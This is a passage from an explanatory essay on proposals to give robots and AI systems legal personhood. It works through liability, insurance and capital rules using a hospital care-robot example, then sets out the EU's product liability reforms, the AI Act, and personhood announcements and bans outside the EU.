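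Whether they are right depends on who else would remain liable, which the Parliament left open. Making a robot a legal person does not by itself release anyone else from liability. A statute could add the robot to the list of defendants or make it the only one. Suppose, for example, that a robot with electronic personhood causes €200,000 of damage to a patient and has €20,000.

| Arrangement | Robot pays | Others pay | Patient recovers | Patient is short |
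|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim stops at the robot | €20,000 | €0 | €20,000 | €180,000 |
| The manufacturer is liable for the rest | €20,000 | €180,000 | €200,000 | €0 |
| Insurance covers the whole sum | €0 | €200,000 | €200,000 | €0 |

Under the first arrangement, the patient has the single defendant that supporters promised, but she recovers only a tenth of her loss. Under the second, she recovers her full loss if the manufacturer is solvent and she can establish its liability. If she has to prove a defect and has an even chance of succeeding, she can expect €20,000 from the robot and, on average, €90,000 from the manufacturer. The robot's small fund helps somewhat in that case, because she receives it whether or not she proves the defect. Under the third, she recovers her full loss whether or not the robot is a person.

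The shield also affects whether the accident happens. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of causing this accident during its working life, and a €1,000 latch on its arms would prevent it. Without the latch, the average damage is 1% of €200,000, or €2,000, so the latch is worth fitting, and a manufacturer that is liable for the full damage will fit it.

If patients can instead claim only against the robot, and the manufacturer provided its €20,000, the manufacturer can lose at most that sum, or an average of €200 per robot. Fitting the latch would cost the manufacturer €800 more than it saves, so it leaves the latch out. Across 10,000 robots, the manufacturer saves €10 million on latches. About 100 patients fall and suffer €20 million of damage, of which the robots pay €2 million.

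The €1,000 latch is worth buying only if the robot holds at least €100,000, since 1% of that is €1,000. Even then the patient would be €100,000 short, so a fund big enough to encourage care may be too small to compensate the victim. If the robot earned its own money, as in Delvaux's 2016 draft, and no human can ever withdraw it, nobody loses anything when a court awards the €20,000 to the patient. The incentive to buy the latch then falls from €200 to zero.

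Manufacturers do have other reasons to fit latches. Safety regulations may require them, and hospitals will avoid a robot known for dropping people. But regulators cannot foresee every danger, especially in a machine that learns, and a hospital may not hear about accidents elsewhere until it has bought the robot. Liability is most useful when only the manufacturer knows about a precaution, so weakening it in those cases would be a mistake.

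### Insurance without personhood

Insurers routinely pay for the damage people cause with cars, even though cars are not legal persons. A legislature could require the hospital to insure each of its robots, record the policy under the robot's registration number, and let injured patients claim directly from the insurer. The patient would deal only with the insurer and, if the policy paid without proof of fault, would not have to trace fault through the supply chain. If the insurer thought the manufacturer was to blame, it could pursue the manufacturer itself, and could better afford expert witnesses than the patient could.

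In the example, the insurer would charge the hospital €2,000 for the expected damage and perhaps €300 for its own costs. If it can check that a robot has the latch, it can reduce the premium to about €300. The hospital then saves €2,000 in premiums by buying a robot with a €1,000 latch, so it will ask manufacturers for one. If the insurer cannot check, it charges €2,300 either way, so the premium gives nobody a reason to pay for the latch. Inspections and claims against careless manufacturers are therefore important to the scheme, with or without electronic persons.

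Solum's insured trustee, Delvaux's victims' fund and the compulsory insurance scheme Delcker describes, which would be fed by the wealth a robot accumulates, all pay the victim from insurance or a fund. A robot could hold the policy only if it were a legal person, but the hospital can hold it at no greater cost. The resolution listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as separate options, and Leaders League quotes Delvaux recommending mandatory insurance alongside her preferred approach to liability.

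Personhood might add more for software with no fixed body or obvious owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) treats personhood as a divisible bundle of rights and responsibilities, one use of which is to create a target that the law can sanction. Arbel and co-authors (2026) propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) explains that AI agents need computing power and money to act. If they keep both in a registered entity, a court can find and confiscate these resources, which it could not do if an anonymous swarm of copies held them.

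That is a sensible reason for registering assets, but it hardly applies to a lifting robot in a hospital ward, whose owner is easy to find. It also doesn't settle how large the fund should be. A victim who wins €200,000 against an A-corp with €20,000 is in the same position as the patient in the table unless the law also lets her claim from the A-corp's owners.

### Shields and empty defendants

Joanna Bryson, one of the fourteen people who wrote the British principles, examined these risks in 2017 with two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, but objected that rights and duties on paper have little effect if nobody can enforce them. They expected people to use robots to shield themselves from liability, and robots to violate people's rights without anyone being able to hold the robots to account.

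Their main example of a shield is the International Tin Council, an organisation through which states intervened in the world tin market. The council had its own legal personality and ran up large debts, which it could not pay when the price of tin collapsed in 1985. The creditors turned to the member states, but their contracts were with the council alone, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no rule that made the states liable for its debts. Because the council was an unusual kind of legal person, the judges had no precedents that could help the creditors. A new electronic person would raise the same difficulty.

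Courts sometimes make a company's owners pay for its liabilities, which lawyers call piercing the veil. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant doubted that people harmed by robots could count on this, because judges do it cautiously and only in exceptional cases. They quoted two American scholars who compared it to lightning, "rare, severe, and unprincipled". That uncertainty makes it hard for a patient to justify spending €40,000 on a lawsuit.

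Piercing the veil also requires somebody behind the legal entity. Every company has shareholders and directors, but a robot might operate for years after anyone last gave it instructions. Bryson and her co-authors asked who would represent such a robot in court and what would happen once its money ran out. Courts can demand an apology from a person without money or, in some cases, imprison them, but neither would accomplish much with a robot. Money is not always enough either, since the United Nations has legal personality and ample funds, yet people it has harmed still have no reliable procedure for suing it.

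Legislatures can mostly avoid the risk of a robot with no one behind it by refusing to register one unless a person or company remains answerable for it. The use of electronic persons to shield people from liability is harder to prevent, because legal persons are often set up to protect the people behind them. It is also the more immediate risk, since it doesn't require an especially advanced robot. If the law allowed it, a manufacturer could use an electronic person to avoid liability for a simple floor-cleaning machine.

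Supporters have two plausible replies. The first is a capital rule, under which nobody may operate an electronic person unless it holds enough money to pay for the damage it might cause. Bryson and her co-authors considered an initial deposit and objected that money can be withdrawn from an account as easily as it is deposited. But the law could block withdrawals. If each robot in the example had to keep €200,000 in a locked account, the patient would recover everything and the manufacturer would fit the latch.

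Requiring capital for each robot is an expensive substitute for insurance. A hospital group with 1,000 robots would have to lock up €200 million, although it could expect only ten accidents costing €2 million over the robots' working lives. An insurer can cover the same risks with far less capital because it knows that very few of the robots will cause an accident.

The other reply is recourse, meaning that the owner or manufacturer must pay whatever the robot cannot. This removes the liability shield with few drawbacks, and it resembles Teubner's scheme, in which the company is liable for the machine's breach. But if the owner has to pay the last €180,000, the patient could just as well claim the whole €200,000 from the owner, so the robot's legal personality would save her one step at most.

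### Splitting assets and sharing defects

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has tested these replies in an economic model. Lawrence Solum posted the abstract and recommended the paper on his Legal Theory Blog, in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats personhood for AI as a grant of separate assets and limited liability, and asks when people would still have good reason to be careful under such a grant. He finds three differences between AI entities and ordinary firms.

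The first is that people can create AI entities at almost no cost, which lets owners split their activity among many of them. A firm with 50 robots and €1 million in capital has €20,000 per robot. If one entity holds all the robots, a patient with €200,000 of damage recovers the full amount. If the firm places each robot in its own entity, the total capital is unchanged, but the patient can recover only €20,000. Grouping the robots in threes raises this to €60,000, which leaves €140,000 unpaid. These figures are illustrative, but they fit Zucca's finding that even entities of a few units preserve most of the liability shield.

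A capital rule applied to each entity separately cannot prevent this unless it requires the full €200,000 from each, which causes the waste described above. Recourse against the owner can also fail, because the owner may be another company with no money. Zucca proposes adding up liability across all entities under common control, so that the patient can reach the full €1 million however the firm has divided it.

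Shared defects are harder to insure against. If 10,000 robots each have an independent 1% chance of causing a €200,000 accident in a given year, an insurer can expect about 100 accidents and €20 million of claims. There will rarely be more than 130 accidents, so a fund of €26 million is nearly always enough. But AI entities often run on the same underlying model. If there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes every robot drop a patient, and the robots are otherwise safe, the expected damage is still €20 million a year. But in a year when the fault occurs, the claims come to €2 billion, and a fund of €26 million would pay each patient about €2,600.

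This is an extreme case, since people would probably switch the robots off before every one of them had injured someone. But it shows why pooling, on which both insurance and Teubner's risk pool depend, works less well when the risks are connected. A hospital can service its own robots, but only the developer can try to prevent this kind of damage by testing the update. According to Zucca, current liability rules make developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

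He compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells the risk to investors. Rules for that market require the lender to keep at least 5% of the risk, so that it has some reason to lend carefully. The developer is like the lender and the victims are like the investors, except that the victims never chose the risk and cannot price it. If a developer had to bear 5% of the €180,000 that a robot in the original example cannot pay, its share would be €9,000. With a 1% accident risk, its expected loss would be €90, too little to justify a €1,000 precaution. Zucca concludes that the developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the firms using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, it would have to bear the full harm from its defects.

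His third point is about how regulators set capital requirements for insurers. A common standard requires enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, or all but the worst year in 200. If the faulty update were slightly rarer, with a 0.4% chance each year, the expected damage would still be €8 million a year, but the event would fall outside the 99.5%, so the rule would require no capital for it. A developer that spent €1 million a year to eliminate the defect would see no reduction in its capital requirement. The rule can therefore provide almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures, even though these would injure the most people.

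Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities can work if liability extends across entities under common control, if developers are liable for defects in their AI models and hold capital to pay, and if regulators judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. These results come from a model, and nobody has yet tried the arrangement. Still, they are a fairly decisive answer to the supporters' first reply, because they show that capital rules can protect victims only alongside extensive liability for the companies behind the robot. A manufacturer that hoped to escape liability would have little use for an electronic person on those terms.

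Insurance without personhood still has some of these problems. Robots insured by the hospitals that own them would still share their developer's defects, and an insurer can still run out of money. But a legislature would not have to decide how to divide assets among separate robot persons.

### The human-rights objection

The claim about human rights drew much of the press attention. The headline of Cuddy's Euronews report, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, was only about rights. The signatories had argued that a status modelled on natural persons would give a robot rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship, which would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

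This argument is separate from the one about liability. A patient could still be left €180,000 short if robots had no human rights, and a law that made robots citizens could keep manufacturers fully liable. It is also an objection to something the Parliament had not proposed, since members had asked only about a status for paying damages.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes the natural persons that legal systems recognise, whose basic rights rest on facts about them such as their dignity, from the fictional persons, such as companies, that legal systems create for practical purposes. It treats the two categories as mutually exclusive. An electronic person that exists to pay damages would be a fictional person, like a company, so it would not acquire a right to dignity or citizenship merely because a statute called it a person.

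The sociologist James Hughes, who thinks that future robots might deserve rights, told Gizmodo that it was circular to say that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights. If the signatories meant that a robot's rights might conflict with those of humans, he said, the same is true of all rights. The RENFORCE Blog writer offered a more charitable reading, in which human rights rest on a history and philosophy that people cannot easily share with robots, and rights for robots might restrict those of natural persons. That would be a reason to avoid the natural-person model, but not to reject a fund with a registration number.

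Even a company-like status would give a robot some rights. A robot cannot hold €20,000 for its victims unless it can own property, and the European Convention on Human Rights already protects the possessions of companies. If a state created electronic persons, then abolished them and took their funds, somebody might bring a claim on a robot's behalf. A legislature could reduce that risk by having a public body or an insurer hold the money, so that the robot would not need to own anything.

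## What the European Union adopted instead, 2018 to 2026

The EU rewrote its product liability rules instead of creating electronic persons. The European Commission did not propose electronic personhood, an expert group advised against it in 2019, and the Parliament dropped the idea in 2020. Under the new liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product and people injured by complex machines have less to prove. A companion proposal on carelessness in making or using AI failed, so national law still decides most claims against a hospital that uses a robot.

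### The Commission's answer

The Commission replied to the 2017 resolution within three months. According to the National Law Review, it published a paper on 16 May 2017 announcing initiatives on product liability and safety, certification and insurance schemes for autonomous cars, and research funding. Parltrack lists the formal response as SP(2017)310. The Commission did not go on to propose the directive on robots that the Parliament had requested.

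The European Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018, two weeks after news of the experts' open letter against electronic personhood. The strategy refers to the resolution in one sentence and a footnote, and never mentions legal or electronic personality. Much of it is about investment. The Commission wanted public and private investment in AI to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and more than that in each year of the following decade.

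No published draft shows that officials had planned to include personhood in the 2018 strategy, so the letter may not explain its absence. Officials had been examining liability for new technologies since 2015, and the strategy continued that work. In it, the Commission acknowledged that advanced robots may act in ways nobody envisaged when they first went into operation. It promised guidance on the 1985 product liability directive and a report on gaps in the law, both by mid-2019, and enlisted an expert group to help. The Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 19 February 2020, more than seven months late and after the expert group had finished its work.

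### The experts' reasons

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for the purposes of liability (finding 8). The group thought that harm from even fully autonomous technology generally comes from risks attributable to people or companies. Where it does not, the group preferred new laws directed at individuals over creating a new category of legal person.

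The experts accepted that a legislature could, in theory, create a person with duties and no rights. But anyone who has to pay damages needs assets. In the experts' example, a self-driving car is liable instead of its operator. Somebody must then pay the car's insurance premiums or give it money, and it is unclear who. If the money runs out, victims will pursue whoever benefits from the car, which the experts called "piercing the electronic veil". If the car can pay as much as existing liability and insurance rules would provide, its legal personality is a mere formality.

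This is a good, short version of the case against liability shields. The experts applied it only to liability and took no position on whether an AI could one day sit on a company's board.

In one example of the experts' alternative, a hospital's surgical robot malfunctions and injures a patient, even though the staff have taken every possible care. Nobody could have foreseen the malfunction, and it has nothing to do with the robot's condition on delivery. If a human doctor employed by the hospital had made a comparable mistake, the hospital would be liable under national rules on employers. The experts thought the patient should not be worse off because the hospital used a machine. Gunther Teubner had wanted much the same result, but he would have given software a partial legal status to reach it.

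A court would still need a standard for judging the robot's performance. The experts would start by comparing it with human staff, then compare it with similar technology once machines outperform people. Suppose nurses drop one patient in 100,000 lifts and good robots drop one in 400,000. A robot that drops one in 200,000 is safer than a nurse, but the hospital could be liable if it should have been using a better model.

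The Expert Group reserved strict liability mainly for machines that move around in public and can do significant harm, such as delivery robots. The operator would be liable, meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from the machine. That might be the company supplying continuous updates rather than the owner. The experts thought strict liability might not suit stationary surgical robots, because patients usually have a contract to rely on. A lifting robot confined to a ward would probably be exempt too, but strict liability might apply to a heavy one that drives itself through the hospital lobby.

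Andrea Bertolini, one of the experts Mady Delvaux had credited with the idea of electronic persons, criticised the report in an article with Francesca Episcopo. They objected that the report covered too wide a range of technologies and that its division between high-risk and low-risk applications could create legal uncertainty.

Another recommendation was to require producers to build in recording equipment where the records would typically be needed to establish what happened. If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the log should have proved, unless the defendant showed otherwise. An operator who had to pay because of a missing log could recover the money from the producer. A patient who does not know why the robot's arms opened would benefit more from these rules than from the right to sue the robot.

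The experts were due to present the report to the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee on 9 January 2020. Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability* said the Commission might well ignore the previous Parliament's calls to give robots legal personality.

### The Parliament turns away

A newly elected European Parliament took up liability again in 2020. In its resolution of 20 October, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), Parliament observed that harm involving AI is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, and concluded that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems" (paragraph 7). In a recital of the attached draft regulation, it proposed that any reform begin by clarifying that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

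The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. Members voted on the whole text, so the result does not show how many opposed electronic persons. Still, few can have objected to the passage on electronic persons strongly enough to vote against the resolution.

The Parliament still thought existing law was inadequate, because opacity and autonomy could make it impossible to trace harm to a particular human decision. It proposed making the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable without requiring the victim to trace the harm to such a decision. Under the draft regulation, operators of high-risk systems on an official list would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would be liable for fault, which the court would presume unless the operator proved that it had taken proper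 care. Strict liability would also apply to an unlisted system that repeatedly caused serious harm.

This might have helped hospital patients less than pedestrians. To explain what makes a system high-risk, members contrasted unidentified people in a public square with surgical patients, who have usually consented to the machine's use. The presumption of fault would have helped patients, but a hospital could have rebutted it by showing that it had taken care.

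The Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme. It admitted that insurers had little data for pricing the risks, and that leaving compulsory cover entirely to the market could lead to disproportionately high premiums, so it asked the Commission to work with insurers on the problem. It had more success with its request for a review of the 1985 product liability directive, including whether software was a product and whether to reverse the burden of proof in clearly defined cases.

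### The revised Product Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a new product liability directive on 28 September 2022, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it as Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on 23 October 2024. It keeps the basic principle of liability without proof of carelessness but replaces the term "producer" with "manufacturer".

The new rules expressly treat software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs inside a robot or on a remote server. Lawyers had disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software supplied without a physical object. The new rules do not apply to free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a robot it sells is liable if the software makes the robot defective.

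The injured person can sue the manufacturer of the robot and the maker of a defective component, including software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, the firm that stored and shipped the product. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name one of these companies within a month of her asking, and some online platforms can also become liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is liable for the modified product as its manufacturer.

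The directive also removes two limits on compensation. Victims no longer bear the first €500 of property damage, and member states can no longer cap what a producer pays for injuries from identical items with the same defect. The 1985 directive allowed a cap of €70 million or more. If a faulty update made 10,000 robots each injure one patient, with damages of €200,000 per patient, a €70 million cap would leave each patient with €7,000.

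EU directives bind governments, which must turn them into national law. The deadline for this directive is also 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025, leaving parliament about a year to pass it. Delay matters because a victim generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If her country misses the deadline, she has weaker options than a statute she could cite against the manufacturer. A court should interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might claim her loss from the state.

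### The care robot under the new rules

If a lifting robot that changes its grip by trial and error drops a patient in its eighth month on the ward, her lawyer first has to check when the robot went on the market. If the manufacturer supplied it before 9 December 2026, the old rules generally apply, even to an accident in 2030. If a later software update substantially changes the robot, the robot may count as a new product, and she could argue that the new rules apply.

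If the new rules apply, she can sue the robot's manufacturer and the firm that made its control software, if that software was defective. Each is liable to her for the full amount, and they can divide the cost afterwards. The hospital and the nursing agency are not liable under the directive merely for using the robot. If the hospital installed unauthorised software that changed how the robot lifts, it might count as a manufacturer.

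She then needs enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the hospital's incident report, her medical records and a nurse's statement that the arms opened mid-lift. With that, she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which might include logs, test results and update history. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the material in a form she can understand, rather than as unexplained numerical weights.

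She must still prove a defect, but under the directive the court presumes one if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to disclose, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Arms that open while holding a patient look like an obvious malfunction. If she establishes the defect, the court presumes that it caused a broken hip, since that is a typical result of a fall.

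The case is harder if the arms stayed closed and the robot held her at an angle that an expert might or might not call unsafe. In claims like this, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult despite the disclosure, for instance because of technical or scientific complexity, and she shows that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

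Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer could also argue that the dangerous grip did not exist when the robot left the factory. That defence no longer works for a defect that comes from software within the manufacturer's control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge its safety. A recital adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This almost completely settles who owes compensation in Matthias's example of the galloping robot dog.

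The rule is also simpler than the Parliament's 2017 idea of dividing liability according to how long a robot had been trained. The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the nurses' training of the robot contributed to the bad grip, but it can make a separate claim against their employer.

An injured person's claim can still fail if the manufacturer proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, up to the time the robot left its control, could not have revealed the defect. The expert group had wanted to abolish this defence for digital technologies, but the directive keeps it and lets member states exclude it under certain conditions. The test is demanding because the manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. But if the robot uses a learning system, the manufacturer might plausibly argue that nobody knew how to discover the flaw.

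The presumptions can determine whether a claim is worth bringing. Suppose, using invented figures, that another patient has a €60,000 injury and would have to spend €40,000 on lawyers and experts, which she could not recover even if she won. With a 50% chance of proving a defect, she would win €30,000 on average, less than the lawsuit would cost her. If the new rules raise her chance to 80%, the average rises to €48,000 and the claim becomes worthwhile, without any need for an electronic person. The rules might also reduce her costs.

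### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

On the day it proposed the new product rules, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The Commission left out the strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators that the Parliament had proposed in 2020, and promised only to review the need for them five years after member states had to apply the directive.

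Under the proposal, courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could presume a breach of duty if a company refused. They could also presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system to act as it did.

If the nursing agency had ignored the robot's weight limit, the patient would have had to prove that breach, show that it probably influenced the robot's movement, and prove that the movement injured her. The court could then have presumed that the breach caused the movement, a link hidden inside the software. If the agency had followed the manual, the presumption would not have helped her, because she would have had no fault to prove.

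In its work programme of 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach. Across the programme, the Commission promised simpler rules and fewer burdens for business. It withdrew the proposal later that year.

Axel Voss, the German member who was steering the proposal through the Parliament and had drafted the 2020 resolution, accused the Commission of choosing a Wild West approach that would benefit only the big technology companies. Other members had been unenthusiastic about the directive, including Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who drafted the internal market committee's opinion and had called it premature and unnecessary. The Commission was right that the proposal was in trouble, but it made agreement impossible by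 announcing the withdrawal while members were still working on the text.

Another criticism is that the withdrawn directive was not worth saving. In a 2025 study for the Legal Affairs Committee, Bertolini argued that the EU should make a single operator strictly liable for a high-risk AI system. This would avoid the expense of establishing fault, and the operator could insure against the risk or recover from others in the supply chain. The directive would only have made a difficult lawsuit slightly easier, though that would still have helped people with no product liability claim.

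Many parties harmed by robots cannot claim under the product liability directive. Suppose the robot that dropped the patient also wrecked a €40,000 scanner belonging to a leasing company. The directive compensates only natural persons and excludes property used solely for professional purposes, so the company has to rely on its contract or on national fault law. A patient whom the agency injured by misusing a safe robot is in a similar position, though her injury may be much worse than the company's loss.

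EU product liability law also does not cover purely financial loss. If software that ranks elderly people for home care wrongly puts a man near the bottom of the list, and he spends €8,000 on a private carer as a result, he has no product liability claim because the error did not injure him or damage his property or data. He may have remedies under administrative or discrimination law, or against a careless provider, but these vary by country.

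Finally, a robot may injure someone even though it is not defective and everyone used it properly. The withdrawn directive would not have changed the outcome. Only strict liability for the operator, liability like an employer's for its employees, as in the experts' comparison, or insurance that pays regardless of fault would change it. The EU has adopted none of these for robots in general.

### What the AI Act does

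The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the safety of AI systems rather than compensation for the harm they cause. It prohibits some uses of AI and places most of its other duties on "providers", who develop a system or put it on the market under their name, and "deployers", who use it professionally. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test the system, keep technical documentation, enable automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to supervise it.

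If the care robot is high-risk because its AI is a safety component of a medical device or machine that needs independent certification, its manufacturer is the provider and the agency that operates it is a deployer. An authority can fine them for breaking the rules, but the fine does not go to the patient. She can complain to the authority, but the Act itself gives her no claim for damages.

The Act can still help her indirectly. If the manufacturer broke a safety requirement meant to prevent such falls, she can use the breach to have the robot presumed defective under the product liability directive. If the agency left the robot unsupervised, she can cite this in a negligence claim. However, the high-risk duties for AI built into regulated products do not apply before August 2027. For accidents before then, she would have to rely on older rules for machinery and medical devices.

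### What became of the 2017 requests

Much of the Parliament's 2017 list now exists in some form, usually for AI or products in general and not for robots.

| Request or option in 2017 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common definitions of smart robots | A legal definition of AI systems, but none of smart robots |
| EU-wide register of advanced robots | A database of certain high-risk AI systems, not of individual robots |
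| European agency for robotics and AI | An AI Office inside the Commission and a board of national representatives |
| Codes of conduct | Voluntary ethics guidelines (2019) and voluntary codes under the AI Act |
| Black boxes and kill switches | Binding duties on logging and human intervention for high-risk systems |
| Access to code and data after accidents | Court-ordered disclosure in product liability cases |
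| Compulsory insurance for robots | No general EU requirement |
| Compensation fund | Left to member states |
| Limited liability for those who pay into a fund | Not adopted |
| Electronic persons | Not adopted |

The AI Act's database is a weak match for the proposed register. Providers enter their systems in it for public scrutiny, but an injured person cannot use it to find out who would pay compensation, and there is no fund for it to list. Robots that are high-risk only because they fall under product safety law do not have to be in it.

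The AI Office, which the Commission set up in early 2024, comes closer to the proposed agency. It employs technical specialists, as members of Parliament had wanted, but it is part of the Commission and concentrates on general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies adapt to many uses. National authorities supervise most products, so a hospital with a dangerous lifting robot would normally deal with one of them.

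Insurance is the most important omission. The new product rules give the patient a better claim against the manufacturer but do not ensure that the manufacturer can pay. Member states may, but do not have to, set up or use schemes to compensate victims who cannot recover damages from anyone, preferably without public money. The patient is better off if the robot counts as a medical device. EU rules adopted in April 2017 require manufacturers of these devices to have sufficient financial cover for product liability claims, in proportion to the risk and the size of the company. The Commission had proposed those rules in 2012, so they did not originate in the robot resolution.

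Most of the list is difficult to trace to the 2017 resolution. The AI Office, the logging duties and the new product rules came after years of further reports, and after products such as ChatGPT had made AI a much larger political subject. The European Parliament cited its 2017 resolution in the 2020 one, which documents a link between the two requests. There is no comparable evidence that officials based the AI Office on the Parliament's plan for a robot agency.

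Members removed a proposal for collective claims from the resolution before adopting it in 2017, but the proposal has since fared better than several they kept. A 2020 directive on representative actions allows approved consumer organisations to seek compensation from companies on behalf of many people, including under the product liability rules. Patients injured by the same faulty robot could therefore share the cost of an expert witness.

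None of these laws creates an equivalent of electronic personhood. Alexander and colleagues found in 2025 that AI systems are objects, not persons, wherever their legal status has been decided. Under EU law, the care robot and its software are both products, and the patient sues the companies that made them.

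## Robot citizenship, bans and new personhood proposals outside the European Union, 2017 to 2026

Several governments also took up the legal status of robots in 2017. Saudi Arabia and a Tokyo ward each gave a machine an honorary title. Estonia and South Korea considered giving robots a real legal status but did not, and several American states have since forbidden it. In 2026 Argentina's government proposed allowing companies run by software, without employees, then promised under pressure to require someone to be responsible for them.

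### Sophia and Shibuya Mirai

On 25 October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot from the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Saudi officials were using the conference to attract foreign investment, and the announcement made headlines around the world. Some of the coverage was hostile, because Saudi women still needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad and few foreign workers could hope to become citizens.

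Citizens can normally own property and sue, and they cannot be owned. But Hanson Robotics continued to exhibit Sophia as its product, and no Saudi decree or court decision is known to have given the announcement any legal effect. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) calls the citizenship honorary, which seems right. If Sophia had injured an audience member, that person would still have had to sue Hanson Robotics or the organisers.

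A few days later, the Tokyo ward of Shibuya gave a residence certificate to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy. People could talk to it on a messaging app, and the ward hoped it would make local government more approachable. The certificate gave the chatbot no entitlement comparable to the primary school place that a real seven-year-old resident would have. Japanese municipalities had already issued such certificates to cartoon characters and, in 2003, to a seal that had swum up a river in Yokohama, and nobody took the seal's certificate to give it legal standing.

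In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the Singapore law professor Simon Chesterman (2026) dismisses the Saudi and Japanese announcements as publicity stunts. He puts the European Parliament's resolution in the same category, which is unfair. Members of the Parliament had spent two years on a text that formally requested legislation, and they asked for a study of electronic persons because they were worried about compensation, which the Saudi and Japanese announcements did not address.

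### Proposals in Estonia and South Korea

Estonia discussed a status for robots that would have had legal effect. The idea grew out of work on self-driving cars and became known as the "kratt law". In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a servant that a farmer builds from hay or old tools and the devil brings to life. It does whatever work the farmer gives it and turns on him if the work runs out.

In October 2017 Estonian officials were considering a category of "robot-agent", somewhere between a legal person and a piece of property. A program that ordered supplies for a company might then have been able to bind the company to a contract without being a full legal person. But officials had not settled who would pay if the program ordered ten times too much, and the idea never became a bill. In 2019 a government task force on AI concluded that Estonia did not need to change the foundations of its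 law, because a person or company was responsible for what an AI system did. The government kept the word "kratt" as a friendly name for its AI projects.

In South Korea, Park Young-sun, a member of the National Assembly from the governing Democratic Party, introduced a Robot Basic Act in July 2017, but it did not become law. The bill reportedly would have required the state to prepare policies for giving robots the status of electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", and for assigning liability and compensation when robots caused damage. Mady Delvaux had used the same phrase about rights and obligations in her 2016 draft, but the European Parliament removed it five months before Park introduced her bill.

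Like the European resolution, the Korean bill left difficult questions for later. Even if the bill had passed, a patient dropped by a care robot could not have sued the robot until the government decided which robots qualified and where their money would come from. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2020. The Intelligent Robots Act of 2008, with its provision for a charter, remained in force.

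### Bans in American states

Idaho was the first American state to exclude AI from legal personhood by statute. Its House Bill 720, which took effect in July 2022, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". In 2023, North Dakota excluded the same four categories from its general legal definition of a person.

Utah's more elaborate House Bill 249, which took effect in May 2024, forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. The same list includes bodies of water, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects, which suggests that legislators were mainly thinking about nature. Campaigners had been asking for legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake, and rivers abroad had already obtained them. These statutes are therefore weak evidence that legislators in Idaho or Utah had examined electronic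 personhood and rejected it on its merits.

Ohio Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced House Bill 469 in September 2025. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from having legal personhood, owning property, managing companies or marrying. The people who develop and use them would remain responsible for harm. The bill lapses unless Ohio enacts it before the legislative session closes at the end of December 2026.

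The ban on marriage drew some mockery, but scholars take the question it addresses seriously. Alexander and colleagues ask what courts will do when people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance, since no one can marry an object or leave it an inheritance. They also expect countries and states to answer differently, which would create conflicts between their laws.

Declaring AI nonsentient is a stranger use of a statute, because a legislature can decide who may own property but not whether a machine feels anything. The bill also does not need the declaration for its main purpose, since companies are legal persons without being sentient.

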